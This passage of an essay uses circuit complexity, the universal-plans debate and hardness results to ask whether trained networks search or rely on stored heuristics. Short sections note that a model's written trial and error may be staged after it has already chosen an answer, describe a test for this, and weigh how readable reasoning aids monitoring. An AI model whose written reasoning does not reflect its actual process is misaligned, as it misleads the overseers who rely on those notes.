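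This does show something about internal structure, but it rules out less than it may seem to. As in the guessing game, some finite table is good enough for any given size, and the proof shows only that no single table is good enough for every size. It also compares growth rates only up to constant factors. If always turning left worked in half of all new cases, a table with that default would stay within a factor of two of a perfect policy, and the theorem would not distinguish them.

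The proof also counts a policy as a lookup table only if it looks up the complete history. But the corridor rule can be a table with two entries, "at the door" and "not at the door", if the agent looks up only its latest observation. Each entry covers infinitely many histories, so the policy passes the test for structure even though it only does retrieval. The post acknowledges that loops fall far short of agency, and suggests that further assumptions about the environment might lead to a proof of world models or search.

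### From a world model to search

A world model supplies predictions, while search compares plans, and a system can have one without much of the other. The machine with 2,000 stored numbers has an accurate world model and no search. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, an agent had the reverse. It planned routes through a maze of 625 cells using a standard search algorithm and an incomplete map. It reliably fetched a key and opened a door in places where its map had passed their test, but it often got stuck going in circles when they sent it to a pen and paper in places where the map had failed. The agent searched in both cases, and the test detected only whether its map was good.

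If a programmer precomputed a planner's choices, saved them in a table, and then deleted the planner and its model, anyone could still recover the transition probabilities by querying the table with bets.

The case for search is strongest when it combines the theorems with a limit on the machine's size. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth *n* grows doubly exponentially with *n*. Even at modest depths, no real machine could store a separate response to each goal. A real machine that is competent at all of them must therefore hold the transition probabilities in some form and have a compact way to turn them into a response to any goal. Searching through plans and predicting their results is one such way, because the same short procedure works for every goal. Search is therefore a much better explanation of competence at all these goals than of competence at a few familiar tasks.

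Internal search still isn't the only explanation. For the bets about the door, a fixed calculation is enough, because the agent need only compare *r* with the number of times the door usually opens. Other goals may have shortcuts too, and no theorem here excludes a formula that leads from the model and the goal to the right action without comparing plans. These theorems establish how much an agent must know. Excluding the shortcuts would require showing how much computation it takes to get from that knowledge to an action.

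## A trained network as a fixed circuit, partly computed in advance

Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, measures how much computation a task requires by counting the simple operations in a circuit, a fixed arrangement of operations that performs the task. A trained network is such a circuit. It carries out the same multiplications and additions for every input of a given length, using parameters set during training. Much of the work happened before run time, as with a lookup table, but the network still has to calculate something for each new input, as a search program does.

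### Gates, size and depth

A circuit turns an input of fixed length into an output by passing signals through gates. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, use three kinds of gate. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate gives 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. Signals never loop back. The size of a circuit is, roughly, its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. For example, four gates can compute whether two bits differ. An OR gate checks that at least one bit is 1, an AND gate followed by a NOT gate checks that they are not both 1, and a final AND gate combines the two results. The depth is three, because the longest path runs through AND, NOT and AND.

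A small circuit can also compute the last guess in the game with numbers from 1 to 7, with "higher" encoded as 1, "lower" as 0, and the guesses in binary.

| Answers so far | As bits | Next guess | In binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| higher, higher | 11 | 7 | 111 |
| higher, lower | 10 | 5 | 101 |
| lower, higher | 01 | 3 | 011 |
| lower, lower | 00 | 1 | 001 |

An engineer can build this table directly. Two NOT gates and four AND gates detect the four possible pairs of answers, and five OR gates produce the digits of the guess. The circuit has 11 gates and is still recognizably a table because each entry has its own AND gate.

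The searching program can also become a circuit, as long as its running time has a limit. Arora and Barak note that a circuit of size proportional to *C* × *T* can compute whatever a chip of size *C* computes in *T* steps. The circuit contains one copy of the chip for each step, and each copy feeds its result into the next. In the guessing program, one block of gates would work out how many numbers each candidate might leave, and other gates would compare these scores.

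To tell whether a network searches, we therefore need to know what its gates compute between input and output, not just that it can be described as a circuit. In the table's circuit, a signal might mean that the input matches a certain entry, while in the search program's circuit it might mean that guessing 5 could leave two numbers.

The smallest circuit for this task does neither. Each guess in the table above, written in binary, is the two answers followed by a 1, so the circuit needs only two wires and a constant signal, with no gates. The same method works for numbers up to 1,023, where the tenth guess is the nine earlier answers followed by a 1, although a table needs 512 entries for that turn alone. Simplifying either the table's circuit or the search program's circuit far enough would leave only these wires and the constant signal, and nobody could tell from them which circuit was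 the original.

### Weights as advice

A single circuit handles inputs of only one length, so complexity theorists study families that contain one circuit for each length. A nonuniform family may use a separately designed circuit for each length, with no limit on the work that goes into each design. The class P/poly contains the yes-or-no tasks that some such family can solve with circuits whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of input bits, such as *n*² or *n*³.

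Unlimited design work lets these families solve some problems that no program can. Arora and Barak give an example in which all programs are numbered and the task is to say whether program *n* outputs 1 when its input is a string of *n* ones. No program can answer this for every *n*. A circuit family can, because each circuit handles inputs of only one length, and only one string of each length is all ones. Each circuit therefore needs only one stored bit for the answer and a few gates to check that its input is all ones.

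The same class can also be defined using a single program that handles every input length but receives advice along with the input. The advice is a string of bits that may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself. It could describe the circuit for that length, which the program then simulates. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 13*, contrasts advice with a certificate, such as a worked solution that someone can check. A certificate may be made for one particular input, while the same advice has to work for every input of a given length.

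A network's weights resemble advice. The same short program can run a good network or a useless one of the same design, depending on the weights, which are supplied separately and stay the same whatever the user asks. Arora and Barak imagine a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project that looks for one small circuit to solve logic puzzles with up to 100,000 variables, then puts it on a chip. Training a large model similarly takes a very large effort once, after which each use takes little.

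Weights are more limited than advice, which can contain facts that no program could work out, because weights contain only what a training program could find with the available data and computing time. P/poly also describes how circuits grow as inputs get longer, but a trained network is one finite object with a longest input. Any task with a longest input belongs to P/poly automatically, because a table of all its cases has a fixed size. Even growth in proportion to *n*¹⁰⁰ counts as polynomial, although such a circuit could need about 10³⁰ gates for a two-bit input. We therefore need actual numbers to learn anything about a particular network, because we can't learn it from the fact that the network's task is in P/poly.

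### Most functions need enormous circuits

A yes-or-no function of *n* bits assigns yes or no to each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions. There are 16 for two bits, about 4.3 billion for five bits and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for six.

There are far fewer small circuits than functions. Bun counts at most *s*² ways to choose the inputs of each gate in a circuit of size *s*, and *n* + 3 choices for its type, which gives at most (*s*²(*n* + 3))ˢ circuits. If *s* is no more than 2ⁿ/(5*n*) and *n* is large enough, this is at most 2 to the power 0.8 × 2ⁿ, so most functions need larger circuits. For 40 bits, circuits with up to 5.5 billion gates can compute at most one function in 2 to the power 220 billion.

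More careful versions of the argument show that most functions need about 2ⁿ/*n* gates, and that no function needs much more. In *Circuit Complexity*, Fu credits these results to Claude Shannon (1949) and Oleg Lupanov (1958).

| Input bits | Possible inputs | Gates that most functions need |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

The circuit for 40 bits has only a fortieth as many gates as the table has entries, but it doesn't save any storage. Each answer in an ordered list takes one bit, while specifying which of 27 billion signals go into a gate takes about 70 bits. So for most functions, no representation takes much less storage than a plain list. At 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text, no machine could hold the list or the circuit.

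A similar count applies to networks. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 6.5 × 10¹² bits of parameters, so training can give it at most 2^(6.5 × 10¹²) different behaviors. There are 2^(8.8 × 10¹²) yes-or-no functions of 43 bits, which is little more than five characters of text. No training data could therefore teach the model more than a tiny fraction of these functions. Since the model replies sensibly to text thousands of characters long, the function it has learned must be very unusual, with a great deal of structure that a compact system can exploit. We can't tell from the count whether the network exploits that structure by searching.

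### The debate over universal plans

In the late 1980s, robotics researchers argued about whether this count shows that an agent has to think at run time. Marcel Schoppers had proposed in 1987 that a robot should carry a "universal plan", which gives an action for every situation it could meet. His example was a robot stacking blocks while a baby kept knocking them over. With a universal plan, the robot would not have to replan after each disturbance.

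Ginsberg replied in *Universal Planning* (1989) that the plan would be too big to store. He considered a robot with *n* on-off sensors and assumed that every combination of readings could occur. A universal plan is then a function of *n* bits, and he concluded that the number of gates needed to compute it will generally grow on the order of 2ⁿ. (The more precise figure is 2ⁿ/*n*, which is still exponential.) Approximate plans don't avoid the problem, since even a circuit that decides only whether to act faces exponential growth. Ginsberg concluded that an agent must do some reasoning between sensing and acting.

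Ginsberg noticed a difficulty with this argument. A computer that runs a planning program is also a collection of gates, so the same count seems to show that planning is impossible. He answered that people solve such problems by "figuring out what to do", that a machine might copy their methods, and that the world is predictable enough for those methods to work. He admitted that this was a delicate argument.

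The difficulty is more serious than he allowed. If the world is regular enough for a small planner to choose good actions quickly, the function from situations to actions is not arbitrary, and the count no longer determines how large its circuit must be. An engineer could unroll that planner into a circuit of moderate size, which would itself be a universal plan. The count therefore gives no reason to prefer planning at run time to a plan fixed in advance, since both need structure in the task.

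Chapman (1989) made much the same complaint in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. By Ginsberg's reasoning, he wrote, vision would require computation exponential in the number of pixels, and business data processing would require computation exponential in the number of records. He then took up one of Ginsberg's examples, stacking nine labeled blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks allow more than 362,880 arrangements. Chapman used 45 blocks, which allow about 10⁵⁶, and wrote a program that copies any stack of them correctly from every arrangement, using a control circuit of 152 gates. He called the program Blockhead, but it is unrelated to Ned Block's machine.

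The circuit gets information about the scene only through a few movable markers. It places one at the bottom of the stack it has to copy and reads the label there. Then it uses a visual system to find another block with that label, moves a marker to the top of whatever is piled on that block, and moves the pile to the table one block at a time. Once the block is clear, the circuit adds it to the copy and moves the first marker up one place. The procedure doesn't depend on which blocks were in the pile, so most of the differences among the 10⁵⁶ arrangements don't affect what the circuit does.

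The figure of 152 gates somewhat understates the circuitry the program needs, because it leaves out the visual system, which took its information directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already objected that Nils Nilsson solved the fruitcake problem only by adding special sensors, including one that reports which block to move first. Chapman's visual operations are much more general, but they would also require gates. The markers also give the program a memory, which a function of current sensor readings lacks. Chapman cites a result by John Tsotsos that a small amount of memory can reduce the circuitry for vision from exponential to linear in the number of pixels.

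Even with these qualifications, the program is a problem for the view that an agent must reason before it acts. It handles an enormous number of situations with a heuristic, without comparing plans. Chapman says it doesn't have a world model either.

Schoppers defended universal plans on different grounds. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes them as stores of reactions to whole classes of situations, which use more memory to save time. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) rejects the assumption that the sensors vary independently. An average plan for a world with *w* possible states should grow as *w*/log *w*. A world of *N* blocks has roughly *N* to the power *N* states, yet Schoppers found that actual universal plans for it grow only as *N*³. For 45 blocks, there are about 10⁷⁴ states, while *N*³ is 91,125.

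The saving comes from variables. A rule such as "if something is on top of *x*, move it to the table" works for every block, so the plan doesn't need a separate rule for each one. For other domains, Schoppers estimates that if each action has four preconditions, and one of them introduces a variable with 13 possible values, the size of the plan falls to about its square root. A plan with a trillion parts would shrink to about a million.

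Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguishes plans that cover all situations from stores that cover only some and mainly keep the results of earlier planning. He had never opposed preparing for every reasonably likely event. He was concerned with an agent that faces a situation nobody had prepared for and must either plan again or accept the limits of its design.

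Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, praise the ingenuity of both sides but say that neither settled the question formally. They describe two ways to build a complete plan. One is a table of exponential size in which the agent can find an entry quickly. The other is a planner of constant size that works out a shortest route to the goal, takes the first action and plans again from the new situation. The planner uses modest memory but can take an extremely long time. If both break ties the same way, they choose the same actions.

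If a robot replans after every step, its planner has to find shortest routes, because a planner that is merely correct may never finish. Suppose the robot has to switch on a light, and it always plans to close the door if it's open, or open it if it's closed, and then switch on the light. Each plan would work if the robot carried it out in full, but because it replans after the first step, it will open and close the door forever. Whether a plan can be both small and fast depends on the problem, and for some hard problems there is strong theoretical evidence that it can't.

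### What fixed depth adds

A network's size limits how many operations it can perform, and its depth limits how many can run in sequence, each using the result of the one before. The limit on depth can be less restrictive than it first appears. In school addition, each digit may need a carry from the one before, so adding two *n*-digit numbers takes *n* steps. But carry lookahead, a method Arora and Barak mention, works on all the digits at once and takes a number of steps proportional to log *n*.

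Nearly all language models use the transformer, a design that passes its input through a fixed series of layers. One pass produces one token, which is a word or piece of a word. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers and represents each token by 12,288 numbers. Adding up that many numbers takes 14 rounds if each round adds all the pairs at once, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A full pass takes more than 8,000 rounds of addition, by a rough count of the sums that depend on earlier ones. That is a lot of sequential work, but the amount is the same for easy and hard questions.

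William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit more precise. They studied transformers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and proved that everything such a transformer can do in one pass is in a class called TC0. These are the tasks that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can perform when their gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can multiply, divide and sort, but they probably can't track the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps. Like P/poly, TC0 describes what happens as inputs grow, so a particular network may still be deep enough to follow ten swaps, or may have stored the results of common sequences.

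A network can also search within a single pass. To choose among 1,024 candidates, it could score them all at once in separate blocks of gates and find the best with ten rounds of pairwise comparisons. Fixed depth is a greater obstacle when each trial depends on the result of the last. It also limits how far a network can look ahead, because exploring sequences of moves in parallel takes more gates, and the number of gates grows exponentially with the length of the sequences.

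Models can get around the limit on depth by writing intermediate text. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the model can write down the order of the cups after one swap and start from there for the next. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, in theory, a suitable transformer can imitate any finite automaton if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. They also showed that with a polynomial number of steps, it can solve every problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

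The cup example also shows that a model can write out steps without searching. Each swap determines the next arrangement, so there are no alternatives to compare.

### Trial and error in written reasoning

Suppose a user asks a language model what number times 17 gives 1,241. The model might write that 17 × 70 is 1,190, which is too small, then that 17 × 75 is 1,275, which is too large, and then that 17 × 73 is right. This is a search, because the model tests candidates and chooses based on the results. Yet each pass through the network might only multiply two numbers or slightly adjust the last guess, which a heuristic can do.

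If the model instead answers "73" immediately, an observer can't tell whether it divided, remembered the answer or compared candidates inside the pass. A claim that a model searches should therefore specify whether it means a single pass or the model together with its written notes, which may search even if no single pass does. This matters for safety because anyone can read the candidates in the notes, but finding candidates inside a pass requires tools for interpreting the network's internal signals.

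Written trial and error can also be misleading. Training data contain worked solutions with false starts, and a model might reproduce that style after it has settled on an answer. An experimenter can check this by altering the notes so that 73 appears to fail. A model that relies on its notes should then try another number or recheck the multiplication. If it gives 73 without further work, the answer probably didn't come from the written search.

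### Are language models lookup tables?

Some critics say that language models do little more than retrieve what they have memorized. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* treats this as a null hypothesis, a simple explanation to keep until evidence rules it out. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because networks can memorize answers that were assigned at random, where there is no rule to learn. The paper nevertheless concludes that language models are more than Blockheads, because they can flexibly blend patterns from their training data and produce new text.

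*Representation in large language models* uses tests on unfamiliar inputs as evidence against the table view. In one, researchers trained a network on the moves of Othello games, leaving out a quarter of the tree of possible games. When they tested it on games from the full tree, 99.98% of its moves were legal. Another experiment gave a language model 60 examples that paired color names with numerical codes, then asked it to name new colors. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. The researchers then rotated the whole system of codes, so that each color had an unfamiliar code but kept its relations to the others, and the model did about as well, at 36%. When they shuffled the codes randomly, its score fell to 13%.

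These results are hard to explain with a table of complete inputs, but they aren't evidence of search either. A player can make legal moves in Othello by knowing the board position and the rules, without comparing how good the moves are. Knowing which familiar colors are nearby may be enough to name a new one.

A defender of the table view can say that a model retrieves approximately. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a translator that groups English words by pairs of letters and has learned that "kitten" becomes "chaton" in French. The new word "kitty" shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the translator answers "chaton". The paper replies that the groups are themselves representations of features of the input, so approximate retrieval is one way a system might use representations. This is a fair answer to someone who denies that models have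 representations, but it doesn't show whether models search, because the translator never compares two possible translations.

To illustrate why such tests don't prove the presence of representations, the paper gives the example of Maha, a driver who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she succeeds, she may have used a map, tried every road, or followed a habit such as always turning right. Her arrival doesn't show which method she used. It also doesn't show whether she searched, because trying every road is a search without a map, while the habit is a heuristic.

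*Lookup table* can also loosely describe a pattern of success and failure. According to *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. The theory predicts that a model will be far better at chess than at "chmess", a version of chess with altered rules, while a typical human might be only somewhat better. It also allows a model to succeed at a rare task made up of common ones, such as both multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital of Bolivia.

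This theory is about behavior and is compatible with several procedures. A network that had learned to search using the ordinary rules of chess might also do badly if someone changed them. The theory is hard to test until someone defines "sufficiently" similar, because a defender can always explain an unexpected success by finding a resemblance to something in the training data.

Some people in AI safety favor another proposal, that a language model resembles a giant table whose entries are short computations, called circuits. Each circuit performs a limited operation, such as recognizing a pattern or applying a rule. The network holds a vast number of circuits, partly by using the same internal numbers for several purposes, and combines the ones that suit the input. A model like this could be very capable without pursuing a goal through a long internal search. When it worked through a hard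 problem in writing, it would tend to try one familiar strategy after another. Supporters suggest that developers might make such a model safer by finding and suppressing the harmful circuits one at a time.

Critics answer that the description excludes very little. AND, OR and NOT gates are simple circuits, yet they can be combined to carry out any computation with a time limit, including a search. Harmless circuits can also combine into a harmful model, so checking each one separately might not ensure that the model is safe. People, too, rely mostly on quick habits and have limited short-term memory, yet they make long plans.

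Critics also object that a model can carry far more information from one pass to the next than a single token conveys. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys less than 17 bits, which alone would make it hard to keep track of a complicated search, but a transformer can also read internal results from earlier positions in the text, and these hold much more. Reading them still doesn't allow a chain of internal steps longer than the stack of layers permits, because the network moves up at least one layer each time it reads such a result. To go further, a standard transformer has to write a token and start again from the bottom layer. A search that needs more sequential steps than one pass allows must therefore leave part of its work in the text, even if a reader can't recognize it there.

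## Problems whose answers cannot be stored compactly

Some people expect capable networks to search, while others think heuristics may be enough. They disagree first about how much problem-solving ability training can fit into a network of fixed size and depth. If preparation could turn any problem into a small device that answers at once, an observer could learn little about what a network does at run time from its skill at hard problems. Complexity theorists have strong evidence, though rarely proof, that some problems cannot be turned into such a device even with unlimited preparation.

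### Small circuits for hard problems

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of someone at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users, all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but there are far too many groups to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster method.

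This is the clique problem. Its yes-or-no version, which asks whether such a group exists, belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. P is the class of problems a program can solve in polynomial time. The clique problem is one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, which also include the three-coloring of maps. A fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all.

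With unlimited preparation, an engineer could design a separate circuit for each number of users. If these circuits could stay small as the number of users grew, all of NP would lie in P/poly, the class of problems that small circuits can solve when each input size has its own circuit. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, which most complexity theorists think is unlikely.

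The proof is easiest to follow as a game of two moves. An opponent makes a move *u*, the player replies with *v*, and a fast program can compute who has won. "The player can always win" means that for every *u* there is a *v* that wins.

Suppose small circuits can solve every problem in NP. One such problem is whether a given *u* has a winning reply that begins with certain bits, so some small circuit solves it. Copies of that circuit can find a winning reply one bit at a time. The first copy checks whether any winning reply begins with 0. If one does, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The next copy uses that bit to find the second in the same way, and so on. Together, the copies form a larger but still fairly small circuit that produces a winning reply whenever one exists.

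"The player can always win" is now equivalent to "there is a small circuit whose reply wins against every *u*". This changes the order of the quantifiers from "for every …, there is …" to "there is …, for every …". The theorem covers unlimited preparation because the second statement requires only that the circuit exist, however much work it takes to find.

Repeating the exchange reduces a game with any fixed number of moves to a game with two. Complexity theorists arrange such games in levels, known as the polynomial hierarchy, and expect each extra move to allow harder problems. Karp and Lipton proved that if P/poly contains NP, the hierarchy collapses to its second level. Most researchers think that it doesn't collapse, and therefore that no amount of preparation yields small circuits for the clique problem, but nobody has proved this.

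### Planning after unlimited preparation

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis applied similar reasoning to agents in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). They considered an agent that acts for a limited number of steps in an environment with a finite number of states and known probabilities for each action's outcomes. How hard it is to act optimally depends on how much the agent can observe.

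| What the agent observes | Finding the best policy | Using it after unlimited preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | Polynomial time | Easy: store one action for each state and step |
| Nothing | NP-complete | Easy: store one list of actions |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete | No small, fast method, on a standard assumption |

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes the whole polynomial hierarchy. The middle row shows that a policy can be hard to find but easy to store. An agent that observes nothing can't adapt to events, so its best policy is a single list of actions, however long it took to find.

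The last row differs because the best action may depend on everything the agent has seen. An environment built around a logical formula shows how hard this can be. The environment first picks one of the formula's conditions at random. The environment and the agent then take turns setting variables to true or false, with the environment choosing its values at random. The agent sees those values but never learns which condition was picked, and it succeeds if that condition holds at the end.

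Suppose that chance sets *a* to true or false with equal probability, the agent then sets *b*, and the conditions are "*a* or *b*" and "not *a* or not *b*". An agent that always gives *b* the opposite value to *a* always meets both conditions, while one that always makes *b* true meets both only 50% of the time. If chance and the agent take turns setting a hundred variables each, chance can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different histories, and the right value for a variable may depend on the values of all the earlier ones.

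Suppose someone could study one such environment for as long as they liked and write short notes that let a fast program always act optimally. The agent could then be certain of success exactly when some set of notes makes the program succeed under every possible chance outcome. This would reduce a long alternation of choices and chance events to two steps, choosing the notes and then checking every chance outcome, so all of PSPACE would collapse to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis concluded that such notes most likely can't exist in general, even if they are tailored to a single environment.

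The result assumes that the policy is exactly optimal, that the notes, memory and running time grow only polynomially with the description of the environment, and that PSPACE does not collapse. It does not cover agents that perform well but not optimally.

Bart Selman's *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity* (1994) shows that the compact reactive plans Ginsberg, Chapman and Schoppers had argued over cannot always produce shortest routes to the goal unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. If they could, following such a plan from a given situation and counting the actions would give the length of the shortest route. In some domains where shortest routes have polynomial length, it is NP-complete to decide whether there is a route of at most *k* steps. A compact plan for such a domain could be unrolled into a small circuit for an NP-complete problem, and the hierarchy would then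 collapse by Karp and Lipton's theorem.

The requirement that routes be as short as possible is essential. In the usual blocks world, where a robot moves one block at a time, finding a shortest plan is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP). But a robot can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom. This takes at most two moves per misplaced block, and even the shortest plan has to move each of them at least once, so the method never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves. Chapman's small stacking program doesn't conflict with Selman's result because it doesn't try to find the shortest plan.

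In *Preprocessing of Intractable Problems* (2002), Marco Cadoli and colleagues ask more generally which problems preparation can help with. They divide a problem into a fixed part, known in advance, and a varying part that arrives at run time. Preparation may take any amount of time, but the size of its result must be at most polynomial in the size of the fixed part, and the remaining work must take polynomial time.

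Preparing answers in advance helps when few questions are possible. Suppose a rule book mentions 1,000 facts, and each question asks either whether the rules imply that a particular fact is true or whether they imply that it is false. There are then 2,000 possible questions, and a table of 2,000 answers is enough, however hard each answer was to work out. If a question can combine any number of the facts, the number of possible questions grows exponentially with the number of facts, and the table becomes too large.

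A rule book that contains a whole family of hard problems can be used to show that cleverer forms of storage are unlikely to work either. In 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "*x* or not *y* or *z*". With 100 variables, there are 1,293,600 possible conditions on three different variables. Each condition has a switch and a rule that the condition must hold if the switch is on. To pose a 3-SAT problem, a user asks whether certain switches can all be on together, so one rule book of about 1.3 million rules covers every 3-SAT problem with 100 variables. If preparation could always turn rule books like this into a small store that allows fast answers, that store would serve as advice for 3-SAT, and the hierarchy would collapse again.

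### The unproved assumption

All these planning and preprocessing results depend on the unproven assumption that the hierarchy does not collapse. On December 3, 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described P versus NP as an open question. Whether P/poly contains NP is also open, because a proof that it doesn't would prove that P and NP differ. Proving that P and NP differ might not be enough for the planning results, since it could leave open the possibility of small circuits that no single program can find.

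Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He writes that a proof would have to show that no set of weights for a neural network, and no other efficient method, can solve a problem like clique.

Mathematicians know that most functions need enormous circuits, but have great trouble showing this for any particular function in NP. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) gives a record lower bound, as of October, of about 3.5 gates per input bit. By November, *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) had reported a bound that grows slightly faster than *N*, the number of input bits. It shows that some simple functions need a number of gates that grows at least as fast as *N*(log *N*)^η, for some unspecified positive constant η. Even if η were 1, and ignoring other constants, the bound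 would be only 20 million gates for a million bits. To separate NP from P/poly, it would have to outgrow *N*², *N*³ and every other polynomial.

Other assumptions about hard problems have recently failed. The exponential-time hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps, for some positive constant *c*. OpenAI proved it false in October 2026, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps whose exponent grows in proportion to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), apart from a polynomial factor.

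The running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the result leaves the P versus NP question open. The algorithm may also save little time on problems of ordinary size. If the hidden constant were 1, the new exponent would equal *n* at 65,536 variables, so the algorithm would be no faster than trying every assignment. At 2⁶⁴ variables, the exponent would be about three quarters of *n*. But the result shows that a widely used assumption about the need for exhaustive search can be wrong. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the result lowered his confidence that P and NP differ from 97% to 95%, and that a proof the following month raised it to 96%.

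### A limit that needs no assumption

That later proof concerns arithmetic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers, and a quantity called the permanent. For a table of four numbers, with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a larger square table, or matrix, both use every product that takes one number from each row and each column, but the determinant subtracts half of these products while the permanent adds them all.

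If each row of a matrix stands for a worker and each column for a job, with a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 where they can't, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job. If there are two workers and each can do both jobs, there are two possible assignments, so the permanent is 2, while the determinant is 0.

For a 20 × 20 matrix, the definitions of the determinant and the permanent each sum about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs in the determinant let many of its products cancel, and a standard method computes the determinant in a few thousand operations. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ operations for an *n* × *n* matrix, or roughly a million here, ignoring smaller factors.

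In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that this difference can't be removed. He introduced two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, as arithmetic counterparts of P and NP. Roughly, VP contains the polynomials that arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can compute, and VNP contains exponentially large sums of them. Valiant proved that the permanent is as hard as anything in VNP, as *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) recounts. The classes are therefore equal only if small circuits can compute the permanent.

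Progress was slow for decades. In August 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the permanent needs at least on the order of *n*² log log *n* gates, which is still less than *n*³. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that no polynomial number of gates is enough. The program Lean has checked versions of both. Anthropic's proof gives a minimum size of 2 to the power *c*(log *n*)^(4/3), where *c* is some positive constant, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. According to Aaronson, both proofs begin by compressing the problem and finish with diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

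Anthropic's bound equals *n* to the power *c*(log *n*)^(1/3), so the exponent grows without limit, but very slowly. If *c* were 1, the exponent would be 2 for a 256 × 256 matrix and would reach 3 only when the matrix had about 134 million rows. The theorem therefore establishes how the problem grows, but gives no useful minimum for matrices of ordinary size.

But it does cover nonuniform circuits, so circuits for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial, no matter how much preparation goes into them. Converting the permanent into a determinant doesn't avoid this, because the new matrix must also grow faster than any polynomial if each of its entries is a constant plus multiples of the old entries.

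Number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0 are an exception. Adding and subtracting are the same in them, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute.

The exception also suggests why the theorem doesn't settle the question for ordinary Boolean circuits, whose gates work on bits. A Boolean circuit can test whether the number of job assignments is odd by computing the determinant in that number system. An arithmetic circuit over ordinary numbers has no gate for taking remainders or reading digits. It must also compute the permanent as a polynomial, correct for all numbers, whereas a Boolean circuit has to be correct only when each variable is 0 or 1. For example, *x* and *x*² are different polynomials, but they agree when *x* is 0 or 1.

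In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow writes that the closest Boolean counterpart of the new arithmetic theorem would be that certain circuits of polynomial size and small depth can't solve counting problems such as computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones. Even this would be weaker than showing that P/poly doesn't contain NP, and the arithmetic theorem doesn't imply it.

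Fortnow points out that arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean circuits. Deciding whether a Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, even for some very shallow ones. But deciding whether a small arithmetic circuit computes anything other than zero is easy, at least for polynomials of moderate degree, because one can try random numbers. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere gives zero for only a small fraction of inputs, provided the numbers come from a large enough range.

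A trained network isn't an arithmetic circuit in this sense either, because it rounds its numbers and applies operations other than addition and multiplication, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The proof that VP and VNP differ therefore doesn't limit what such a network can do.

### Why these limits apply to search too

Suppose someone proved that every Boolean circuit for a certain clique problem needs at least 10²⁰ gates. A network whose whole calculation amounts to 10¹⁶ gates then couldn't solve every case of the problem. No search short enough to fit within 10¹⁶ gates could solve every case either, so if the network did well anyway, that wouldn't show that it was searching.

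This is because a search program with a time limit unrolls into a circuit. For a standard model of a computer that runs for *T* steps, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) puts the number of gates at no more than a constant times *T* log *T*. Ignoring the constant, a search of 10¹² steps becomes a circuit of about 4 × 10¹³ gates, well below the supposed minimum. A theorem that rules out all circuits of that size therefore rules out every short search, as well as every small table and fast heuristic. Ginsberg ran into the same difficulty when his gate count seemed to rule out planners as well as universal plans.

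If the network answered a thousand test questions correctly, an observer should conclude that those questions were easier than the hardest ones or that the network had outside help. Fortnow notes that even if P and NP differ, neural networks might work perfectly well on the problems people care about. In easier questions, friends might cluster in ways that a heuristic can recognize, or there might be few enough plausible groups for a short search. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the heuristic explanation to the search explanation, or the reverse.

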